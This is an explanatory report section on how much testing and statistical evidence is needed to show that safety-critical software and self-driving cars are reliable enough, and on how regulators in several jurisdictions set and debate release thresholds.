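Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes the need for billions of miles of testing because RAND, Mobileye and Volvo based their estimates on a normal distribution, which Young considers inaccurate when there are few crashes. Using a method suited to zero to ten fatal crashes, Young finds that millions of miles are enough in the United States and China, while Sweden needs 1.9 billion because its roads are safer.

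The objection hardly applies to RAND's figure of 5 billion miles. Over that distance, a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would cause about 43 deaths, which is enough for the normal distribution to work well. Young's and RAND's results differ mainly because Young considers fleets with almost no fatal crashes. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes fewer miles if it is far safer, and RAND's own figure for a fleet with no deaths is also in the millions.

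### Extreme targets and large exposures

Aviation's targets are much harder to confirm. The flight-control limit described earlier, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure.

| Units on test at once | Expected time to the first failure |
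|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. By the rule of three, 10,000 units would have to run for about 340 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate meets the target.

Testing can go faster than real time if the system receives few inputs. If a program handles one input a month and testers can check each in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would take 16 days. This could help with an emergency shutdown system, but not with flight controls or a car's vision system, which process many inputs every second.

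How many times the finished product will be used matters as much as how fast it can be tested. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) compares three systems with very different amounts of use. For each to have a 90% chance of never failing in service, its failure rate can be at most about 0.105 divided by the number of times it will be used. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 28 failure-free tests for every use.

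| System | Uses in service | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection: 2 demands a year for 30 years | 60 | 1,700 |
| Flight-critical system: 400 aircraft, 300 flights a year for 30 years | 3.6 million | 100 million |
| Critical system in a car: 1 million cars, 300 trips a year for 10 years | 3 billion | 85 billion |

A manufacturer can test a reactor's protection system 28 times as much as its owner will ever use it, but nobody can do this for a popular car.

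Like Rushby, Bertolino and Strigini suggest relying instead on the probability that a program has no dangerous faults, because this limits the risk however long the program is used. But they find such claims plausible only for very simple programs or narrowly defined kinds of failure.

They still see value in short tests, which can expose very unreliable systems. The guidance software of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, so a single realistic test would have revealed it.

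### Why extrapolating from fixed bugs does not help

Developers fix faults as they find them, so the failure rate usually falls during testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate this improvement to predict the failure rate after the latest fix. If the trend is steep, a team may seem able to reach an extreme reliability target without a very long test.

Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment on six programs to estimate how long it would take to reach a reliability target by testing and fixing bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix, 0.0026 after the third and 0.00077 after the sixth. Based on a line fitted to the data, each fix removed about three-quarters of the remaining failure rate, so the program would meet its target after 23 fixes. But testers can't fix a bug until it causes a failure, and the 23rd bug would take about 340,000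 years to appear. Across the six programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the updated estimate. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them removes less risk.

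A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. To be confident that it hasn't, the team must run the corrected program for a long time without failure, which brings back the original problem. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) raise a similar objection to extrapolating the rate at which human drivers take over from self-driving cars. They consider such forecasts useful for planning but unsuitable as the basis for a safety claim.

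### What a clean record implies about the future

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to turn a clean record into a prediction. In this approach, an observer starts with a prior, a probability distribution that represents beliefs about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the results. They considered an observer who treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, this observer's probability that the system will survive another t hours is

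P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the future period t equals the failure-free period already observed, t₀, the probability of no failure is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of getting through the next 1,000, and a 95% chance of getting through only about the next 53. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, a system must already have run for a billion hours without one.

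An observer who starts out more confident can predict further ahead, but most of the prediction then comes from the prior. In one example, a system has run for 1,000 hours. To give it an even chance of lasting another million, the observer must have put its chance of surviving a million hours at about 46% before the test, so the test adds very little.

The result can depend heavily on the prior, even when the prior is meant to express ignorance. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to very low failure rates. It reduces the failure-free miles needed to show that a fleet is as safe as human drivers from about 275 million to 176 million, without any new evidence about the cars. Betschinske and colleagues recommend treating all rates as equally plausible until there is an accepted way to justify a different prior.

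### Conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, rather than a full prior. They then use whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's benchmark. Suppose a company aims to build a car 100 times safer than human drivers, with a death rate of at most ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. Before road testing, assessors are 90% confident that it has succeeded. They want 95% confidence in the weaker claim that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, with a death rate of at most p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

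If nobody dies during testing, the least favourable prior has two possibilities. There is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly ε, and a 10% chance that it is barely above p, where clean miles are least able to expose it. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is safe enough are

odds after = odds before × e^(n(p − ε))

The odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, so the miles must multiply them by 2.11. This gives n = ln(2.11) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸), or about 69 million miles.

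| Confidence before testing that the goal was met | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The figure in the middle row is close to RAND's 275 million, so the method reduces testing only if assessors have good reason to start with better than even odds. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence might come from a simple safety system that can override the learned one and that engineers can check by conventional means. However, no number of clean miles could support a claim stricter than the company's goal, because the assessors started with no belief about rates below it.

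A death during testing would greatly increase the distance needed to show that a car met the goal. Zhao and colleagues assume only that the true rate is no lower than 10⁻¹⁵, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. Under the least favourable prior, any car that met the goal would then be almost perfect. A death in such a car would be so unlikely that it would be strong evidence that the car had not met the goal. By their formula, a death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with about 435 million under the classical method.

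The conclusion can still be too optimistic if the records are poor. A log may show that a safety monitor made 4 mistakes in 50,000 decisions without showing whether it braked for no reason or failed to brake. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that assessors who try to use such data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Better logs don't remove all the doubt, because judging whether a car needed to brake means reconstructing what would have happened if it hadn't.

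The basic calculation also assumes that each mile is independent of the last. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops this assumption and finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of failures spread out.

### Building up confidence in stages

A regulator can approve a product before having confidence in its whole service life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this idea to airliners. Flight tests might include only about 1,000 flights, while aircraft of that type may eventually make hundreds of millions. But certification may require confidence only in the first six months, when the fleet is small. If those months pass without failure, they become evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

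The argument also relies on confidence from the development process that the software may have no faults. Without that confidence, deploying in stages does little to reduce the total risk. In Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system still has only an even chance of doubling its failure-free record, however many stages the operator divides the period into. Staging still means that the fleet is smaller when the first failure occurs, and the operator can stop before expanding it. Salako and Muhammad describe a version of this approach for self-driving cars, which limits early deployment and relaxes the limit as evidence grows.

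### Making rare failures appear sooner

Road tests consist mostly of uneventful driving. A simulator can concentrate on dangerous situations, but then the share of tests that end in failure is no longer the failure rate on the road. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each simulated failure a weight:

failure rate = (1/N) × Σ p(x) / q(x), summed over the simulated trips x that fail

Here N is the number of simulated trips, p(x) is the probability of such a trip on the road, and q(x) is its probability in the simulator.

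If a pedestrian steps out in thick fog on 1 trip in 10,000, and a car hits the pedestrian in 1% of those cases but never crashes otherwise, the car crashes on one trip in a million. A developer whose simulator includes this situation as rarely as it happens on the road would have to simulate 50 million trips to see about 50 crashes. If half of the simulated trips include the fog and the pedestrian, 10,000 trips produce about as many crashes. These dangerous trips are 5,000 times as common in the simulator as on the road, so the developer counts each crash as 1/5,000 of a crash, which gives the correct rate of one in a million.

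#### Adaptive sampling

Developers usually don't know in advance which situations are dangerous. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) used simulations to find out. Their simulated car follows another at 70 kilometres per hour and has to brake when the car in front stops. It crashes only if its camera system fails to detect the other car many times in a row.

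They ran ten rounds of 100 simulations. After each round, they selected the runs that came closest to a crash and adjusted the sampling to make similar runs more common in the next. They then compared the resulting sampler with plain sampling and with a naive sampler that also made misses more common.

| Method | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
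| Naive sampler | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Adaptive sampler | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

If the adaptive method's estimate of the crash rate is right, plain sampling would need about 200 trillion runs to produce one crash. The adaptive method found dozens after about 1,100 runs, a speed-up of more than 100 billion times. Its estimate is rough, with a standard error of about three-quarters of its value. The naive sampler found even more crashes, but they were so improbable that its estimate was far too low. The number of crashes a method finds is a poor measure of how well it estimates risk.

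The figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ also depends on a simplified model of the camera system. Simulated images differ too much from real ones, so Innes and Ramamoorthy replaced the system with a statistical model of its errors on real photographs. The model predicts misses based on the other vehicle's type, position and angle, and on how much of it is hidden. It leaves out weather, time of day and reflections, and it can't produce false detections.

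It also treats successive misses as independent once these features are known, the same assumption that caused trouble for the airport signs. If one vehicle in a million had an unusual load that made it invisible to the camera system, the true crash probability would be about 200 million times the estimate.

#### Searching for the edge of safe operation

*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the assurance company DNV, describes a method that searches for failures and then estimates how often they would occur. A statistical model predicts the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and testers run new simulations near it to improve the prediction. They then draw some runs from the suspected unsafe conditions and the rest from ordinary operation, weight the results, and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. DNV reports that, in simulations of a car's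 cruise control and a drone, the method converged faster and gave tighter limits than plain sampling.

The ordinary runs protect against a wrong guess about where failures are likely. If they make up half of all runs, no failure can have a weight greater than 2. But only the ordinary runs can find failures outside the suspected zone, so the search is half as efficient there as plain sampling. DNV acknowledges that the limit holds only if the simulator is realistic and the assumed mix of operating conditions is right.

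Developers can also train the simulated traffic to cause crashes. An artificial driver might learn by trial and error to cut in at the worst possible moment, which could expose weaknesses that no tester would have thought of. But it might also drive as no real person would, exploit a flaw in the simulator, or keep repeating the first kind of crash it finds. Its crashes are of little use for estimating risk until developers weight them by how often people drive that way. The method therefore speeds up risk estimates only if the crashes it finds include the ones most likely on real roads.

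#### Scenarios weighted by frequency

In scenario-based testing, developers list the situations a car will meet, estimate how often each occurs, and simulate the car's response. They then add up the results:

failures per hour = Σ (occurrences per hour × probability of failure in that scenario)

Suppose other cars cut in front of a self-driving car twice an hour, and it mishandles 1 in 10 million of these cases. A child runs into the road once in 1,000 hours, and the car mishandles 1 in 10,000 of those cases. Together, the two scenarios add 3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. Now suppose nobody thought of a mattress falling from a truck, which happens once in 100,000 hours and which the car mishandles one time in ten. This adds 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, more than three times as much as the other two combined.

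Betschinske and colleagues think it is probably impossible to describe every real-world influence. Testers also have to choose values, such as gaps of 20 and 30 metres, and assume that the car behaves similarly in between, which isn't always true. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown that scenario-based testing reduces the total effort in practice.

#### Using near misses

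Near misses are more common than crashes, so they can provide evidence sooner. Extreme value analysis fits a curve to the closest encounters in real driving and extrapolates to the point of collision. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this method has produced estimates consistent with traffic statistics, using far less driving than a count of crashes would need. But the estimate depends heavily on how analysts measure closeness. The method may also miss failures that give no warning, such as when a car that brakes well for everything it detects fails to detect a trailer.

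Betschinske and colleagues reviewed these and other ways to reduce test driving, including redundancy, and found none that could fully replace it.

### When the system or its surroundings change

All this evidence comes from a particular version of a system in particular conditions. A software update can introduce new faults, and deployment in a new city can trigger existing faults more often. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that developers often either count the old evidence in full or discard it all. Counting it in full risks overconfidence, and discarding it wastes useful information.

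Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference so that testing done before a change can still count as partial evidence afterwards. In their example, the car from the earlier calculation has driven 69 million miles without a death. The company then updates the software or moves to a new city, and assessors have some confidence that the death rate will not rise. The number of further miles needed depends on how confident they are.

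| Confidence that the change makes the car no less safe | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If assessors have a 1% doubt that a new software version is no worse than the old one, the company needs 19 million miles of driving, which would be a heavy burden if it applied to every update. If they are only 80% confident, the company needs more than the 69 million miles that were enough for the original car. Assessors were 90% confident that the original met its strict goal, but for the new version they have only the weaker belief that it is no worse than the old one.

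More driving before the change doesn't always reduce the number of miles needed after it. A long clean record makes it unlikely that both versions are dangerous, but it can't rule out that the old version was excellent and the new one is bad. Beyond a certain point, additional old miles give this possibility more weight in the worst-case calculation, so the number of new miles required goes up.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied a similar method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. They assumed 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, since difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenarios was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raised this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 summer scenarios would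 have, and further winter evidence would have added little. The calculation assumes that the car itself stays the same, and the researchers leave software updates to future work.

Developers can test a software update by replaying recorded sensor data through it, so they don't have to repeat every drive. Betschinske and colleagues warn that this works only if the sensors stay the same, because even a different mounting position can affect what the system detects. Old recordings also become less representative as traffic changes.

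Another approach is to keep revising the safety case after release. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Zacchi, 2026) links measurements from operation to particular claims in the case, so new data raise or lower confidence in those claims and in the conclusions that depend on them. Zacchi demonstrates it in a simulation of a system that detects construction cones.

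A system's design can also keep some of the earlier evidence relevant when its learned parts change. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a simple safety system prevents most accidents, the car's overall failure rate might stay roughly constant after such a change. The lidar obstacle detector described earlier could serve as such a safety system. But they treat the constant rate only as a first approximation, because an updated model makes different mistakes, which the safety system may not catch.

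## How safe must a self-driving car be before it is released?

Most laws on self-driving cars compare the car with a human driver. They differ on which human driver they use as the standard, and only the European Union (EU) has suggested a figure for the total risk. Whatever the legal test, the developer has to decide when the evidence is good enough to remove the human driver. People have long disagreed about whether a car slightly safer than a human driver is ready for release.

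### What the law requires

| Rules | Position in December 2026 | The car's risk is compared with | Figure for total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | A manually driven vehicle in a comparable service | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as a suggestion |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force since 2021 | A competent and careful driver | None |
| New UN rules on automated driving | Approved in June 2026, binding version not yet in force | A competent and careful driver | None |
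| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with full operation planned for late 2027 | A careful and competent driver | None |
| United States | No federal safety standard for automated driving | No federal benchmark | None |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles that serve a set area or route, and cars that park themselves. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, meaning no more overall risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The figure of 10⁻⁷ appears only in a footnote. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria and may use another measure if they can justify it. In its comments on the draft, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objected to letting manufacturers set the acceptable level of risk and wanted authorities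 to do so.

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver does something else. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that the regulation refers to collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", which accepts that some other collisions will happen.

The newer UN rules apply to automated driving in general. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The law firm Sidley analysed the draft rules in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) and found no quantitative performance requirements. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. It requires manufacturers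 to explain how they apply the concept and gives no single method priority.

Governments approved the rules in two forms. One is a regulation that binds the countries that apply it, and those countries accept each other's approvals. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and officials quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expect the regulation to take effect in January 2027. The other is a template that each country can choose to adopt. The United States and China voted only for the template.

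Britain's Act requires ministers to set out the detail in a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. The government began gathering evidence for the principles in June 2025. During the preparatory work for the Act, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. They regarded the choice as political.

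In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that mostly concern equipment. No federal rule on the safety of automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The federal regulator can still order a recall if it finds a safety defect, and some states require permits. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment.

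In January 2026, China's representative told a UN working party that its own regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). China has also limited risk by restricting where cars may drive themselves. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved two models for automated driving, one at up to 50 kilometres per hour in Chongqing traffic jams and the other at up to 80 on certain roads in Beijing.

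### Average drivers and careful drivers

The choice of human makes a large difference. In the United States, about 30% of road deaths occur in crashes that involve a driver over the alcohol limit. If such drivers account for only a tiny share of the miles, everyone else's death rate is roughly 70% of the average. A car that was 10% safer than average would then be nearly 30% more dangerous than a sober driver:

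0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.29

Excluding drivers who were speeding, exhausted or looking at a phone would lower the benchmark further. But self-driving cars replace the drivers who are actually on the road, including the drunk ones, so the average across all drivers is the right benchmark for judging whether deaths would rise or fall.

That second comparison is the basis of the positive risk balance. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted the idea in 2017, saying that licensing such systems is justifiable only if they promise to cause less harm than human driving. The criterion counts total harm, so some people may be worse off as long as others gain more. Britain's second aim is a version of this criterion, and its first aim adds a stricter comparison with careful drivers.

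The phrase "absence of unreasonable risk" in the European rules also has a broader meaning. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) quotes the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, which defines unreasonable risk as risk that is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". By that definition, a car could drive more safely than the average driver and still pose an unreasonable risk, for example if its maker knew of a cheap fix for a dangerous fault and didn't use it.

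### The European figure in miles

The American benchmark used earlier was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At an average speed of 30 miles per hour, this is

1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile × 30 miles per hour ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

The EU's figure of 10⁻⁷ is a little under a third of that, or about 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles at the same speed. The comparison depends heavily on the speed. The American rate becomes 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 60 miles per hour, but only 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ at 15, a plausible average for a taxi in a busy city, which is much closer to the European figure.

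The EU figure comes from European accident data for cars, trucks, buses and coaches, so it roughly describes existing traffic, and the comparison doesn't mean that the EU wants cars to be three times as safe as its own drivers. The Commission's research centre, the JRC, acknowledges in its guidance that the figure leaves out how well careful drivers perform and what current technology can achieve, both of which manufacturers should consider under the regulation where data are available. A manufacturer that took both into account would probably set a stricter limit.

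A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each operating 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate 4.5 million hours a year. At the EU's figure, that would mean about one death every two years on average. By the rule of three, confirming the figure with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, or nearly seven years for that fleet. A manufacturer therefore can't confirm it by road testing before release and has to rely on other evidence.

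### Limits on total risk and limits for each scenario

The EU regulation also sets limits for particular situations. If another vehicle cuts in front, an automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at that moment is longer than

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, and β is the car's maximum deceleration, 6 metres per second squared. The car has ρ = 0.1 seconds to start braking and τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. At a closing speed of 20 kilometres per hour, the limit is about 0.71 seconds. The rule applies if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

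The European test requires far more than most people could manage. UN Regulation 157 models a skilled driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach a deceleration of about three-quarters of g. That driver would need about 1.8 seconds to avoid the collision in the test, so a car that only matched the model would fail.

The limit is looser for a shuttle with standing passengers, because hard braking could throw them to the floor. The formula uses a braking rate of only 2.4 metres per second squared for such a shuttle, which gives a limit of 1.32 seconds instead of 0.71.

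Other limits cover pedestrians and cyclists. A car travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour must not hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the car must cut its speed by at least 20 kilometres per hour before impact.

Scenario limits and a limit on total risk detect different problems. A car could pass every listed scenario and still be too dangerous overall because of a situation nobody listed. A car could also have half the permitted death rate, but with all the deaths being cyclists at the same kind of junction. It would meet the limit on total risk, but a scenario limit for those junctions would reveal a fault someone should fix.

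The JRC suggests estimating the total with the frequency-weighted scenario tests discussed earlier, or by replaying whole recorded trips with the new software to see which collisions would have occurred. A third method, testing independent causes of a failure separately, has the same weakness as the argument for redundant sensors. The JRC warns that adding up the estimated risks can be misleading when they come from rare conditions, and recommends combining the estimates with qualitative arguments.

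### From a threshold to a decision

A safety case brings this evidence together. It starts with a claim, such as "this car poses no unreasonable risk in Phoenix", and breaks it into smaller claims until each can be supported by evidence. For example, track tests and simulations might support the claim that the car detects pedestrians at night.

Loba and colleagues separate the argument that the car is safe from the argument that the evidence can be trusted. If a simulator shows that a car rarely hits pedestrians, that result supports the first argument, but the second requires an explanation of why simulated pedestrians behave enough like real ones. They also separate the product from the process that made it, since a good test result means less if the company has no reliable way to find and correct its mistakes.

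Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published more about its process than most developers. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes three layers of safety: hardware, driving behaviour and fleet operations. Before a release, teams analyse hazards, test the software in staged and simulated situations, and estimate how often and how severely it would crash in the area it will serve. Senior managers then review the remaining risk and decide whether to approve the release.

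The company has since set this out as a safety case in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò and colleagues, 2025) gives criteria for approving a release. These criteria include predicted collision risk, cybersecurity, compliance with traffic rules, and whether the car blocks traffic. A new version could therefore fail even if its overall predicted collision risk is low.

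One of Waymo's tests compares its software with a model of a human driver who is always sober and watching the road. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues ran both through reconstructions of fatal crashes in which the simulated vehicle had to respond to someone else's mistake. The modelled driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The modelled driver is a harder benchmark than the average driver, but the set of crashes was small and the test can't reveal kinds of crash that only a machine would cause.

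Waymo's published release criteria don't include passing thresholds, so an outsider can see what the company considers but not how much risk it accepts. Waymo also writes its own safety case and judges whether it is good enough. In Europe, an approval authority reviews the manufacturer's safety case and can order its own tests. No federal body in the United States has to review the safety case before a release.

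### The case for releasing early

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND report, examines how waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars would affect American road deaths over several decades. It compares releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In their model, Kalra and Groves varied how fast people would adopt the cars, how fast the cars would improve before and after release, and how much human driving would change.

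Over the first 15 years or so, early release saved more lives than waiting under nearly all the conditions tested. In the long run, waiting never led to fewer deaths. At best the totals were similar, and in some cases waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

A simplified calculation shows where such large numbers come from. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and that after release self-driving cars take over another 2% of driving each year. They are 10% safer than people in year 1 and improve steadily until they are 90% safer in year 11. Suppose also that they improve as fast in testing as they would on the road. This assumption favors delaying release.

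| What happens after an early release | Lives saved in 20 years by releasing in year 1 | Lives saved in 20 years by waiting until year 11 |
|---|---|---|
| The cars improve as expected | 137,000 | 40,000 |
| The cars stay only 10% safer | 17,000 | 40,000 |
| Early crashes lead to a ban from year 3 to year 15 | 11,000 | 40,000 |

In the first row, early release saves only 80 lives in the first year and about 26,000 in the first ten years. Most of the benefit comes later, because the cars have already replaced a fifth of human driving by the time they become very safe. The case for early release therefore depends more on the cars improving and people continuing to accept them than on the first cars being slightly better.

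The second row assumes that the cars would have become 90% safer if their makers had been forced to wait, which may be unrealistic if the cars need road experience to improve. The third row is a more serious worry. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business the following year.

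Kalra and Groves also assume that a car's safety is known. By the formula that Kalra had used with Paddock, a fleet that was 10% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 22 billion miles to have a 50% chance of proving it from deaths alone. A regulator that required cars to be 10% safer would therefore have to rely on predictions, and an error of a few tens of per cent could mean releasing cars that are less safe than human drivers.

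### What an average can hide

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and elsewhere that being safer than human drivers on average is not enough. One objection is that average safety can improve while some people face more risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, and driverless cars covering the same distance would kill 45 occupants and 35 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 20%, but deaths among pedestrians, who never chose to use the cars, would rise by 75%.

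Another objection is that a good overall record doesn't excuse careless driving. A person who runs a red light and kills someone can't escape blame by pointing to decades of safe driving. Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen argue that a computer driver should owe other people the same duty of care, with the manufacturer responsible if it falls short. On this view, a car that drives carelessly in some recurring situation is defective even if its overall record is excellent.

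American recalls already work partly this way. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in its fleet after cars passed school buses stopped with their lights flashing. Nobody had been hurt, and the company could cite a low crash rate, but it was still unacceptable for the cars to keep passing the buses.

Koopman's third objection is that nobody knows the death rate when the decision has to be made. Developers can count minor crashes much sooner but, as with the near misses discussed earlier, a low rate of minor crashes may not mean a low rate of fatal ones.

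These objections show that a total is an incomplete test, but waiting also does harm. The people human drivers kill during a delay are victims too, even though nobody can name the ones a driverless car would have saved. A rule that no group may ever be worse off would also exclude some valuable technology. Early front airbags, for example, saved many lives overall but killed some children and small adults. Regulators and manufacturers kept airbags and worked to reduce the harm by making them less forceful, adding warnings and advising that children sit in the back.

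Nolte and colleagues agree that harm can include more than injuries and costs, but they think the usual definition of risk can already cover this if "harm" includes damage to other things people value, such as mobility and obedience to the law. An extremely cautious car that kept stopping would reduce one kind of harm and increase another.

The strongest position requires both a positive risk balance and separate checks on the risk to pedestrians and cyclists and on known dangerous behaviour. The positive balance is necessary because a fleet should not kill more people than it saves. The separate checks can catch many problems that don't show up in the total. The effect on deaths would still be uncertain, which is a reason to limit how many cars are released at first.

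### How safe people want the cars to be

Surveys suggest that the public wants more than a small improvement in safety. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of risk from either self-driving or human-driven vehicles. To be tolerable, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one.

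If the American death rate at 30 miles per hour is the baseline, four to five times as safe means about 0.7 to 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. This target is slightly stricter than the EU's figure and far stricter than a 10% improvement.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) studied why people demand so much safety from self-driving cars, in three studies with 4,566 participants. They found that people distrust algorithms and also tend to think they drive better than average. Someone who believes they are three times as safe as the average driver would expect a car that is only twice as safe to increase their risk. The researchers found these attitudes hard to change and warned that they could delay a technology that saves lives.

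Survey answers may not predict behavior. Passengers now take hundreds of thousands of paid driverless rides a week in the United States, and presumably few of them have checked the fatality statistics. But pedestrians and other drivers don't choose whether to share the road with these cars, so a regulator can't treat ridership as proof of public consent. The JRC allows manufacturers to consider the public's low tolerance for crashes by automated vehicles when they set their criteria.

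### Releasing in stages

The staged approach discussed earlier, in which a fleet grows along with the evidence, limits the harm if a developer has misjudged its cars.

Suppose a developer's mistake makes its cars ten times as deadly per mile as human drivers, and each car drives 50,000 miles a year. A fleet of 100 would cause about one death every two years, while a fleet of 100,000 would cause about 545 a year.

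The small fleet also provides useful evidence about injuries. Human drivers would cause about four reported injuries over the 5 million miles it drives in a year. If the fleet caused none, this would be reasonable evidence that it was no worse than people on injuries, and the developer could justify a larger fleet. Those miles provide almost no evidence about deaths, which requires hundreds of millions of miles and would have to come from the larger fleet.

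Where the cars drive matters as much as how many there are. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020 but didn't offer public rides on freeways until November 2025. Freeways have few pedestrians and no traffic lights, but crashes there happen at much higher speeds, and a car can't safely stop in its lane.

Since 2022, the EU has allowed manufacturers to register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift this limit with cars that park themselves, which may go no faster than 30 kilometres per hour. In exchange, these cars must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path, including those that the general formula would excuse.

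A limit that is tolerable for a small fleet may not be tolerable for a large one. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the 1,500 vehicles described above would cause a death about every two years, but a million vehicles in similar use would cause 300 a year. The JRC suggests that making the criteria stricter over time may be good practice.

Software updates can undo the benefit of expanding slowly, because a developer can send a new fault to every car overnight. Developers can also stage updates by giving each new version to a few cars first. The earlier calculations on changed systems showed that even a small doubt about a new version can require millions of miles of new evidence, so most updates will have to rely heavily on simulation.

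Remote help is another common safeguard in early services. Under the EU regulation, a remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes, or tell the vehicle to stop safely, but may not drive it. This helps with problems the car detects, such as being stuck behind a delivery van, but not when it fails to detect a pedestrian, because it then sends no request for help.

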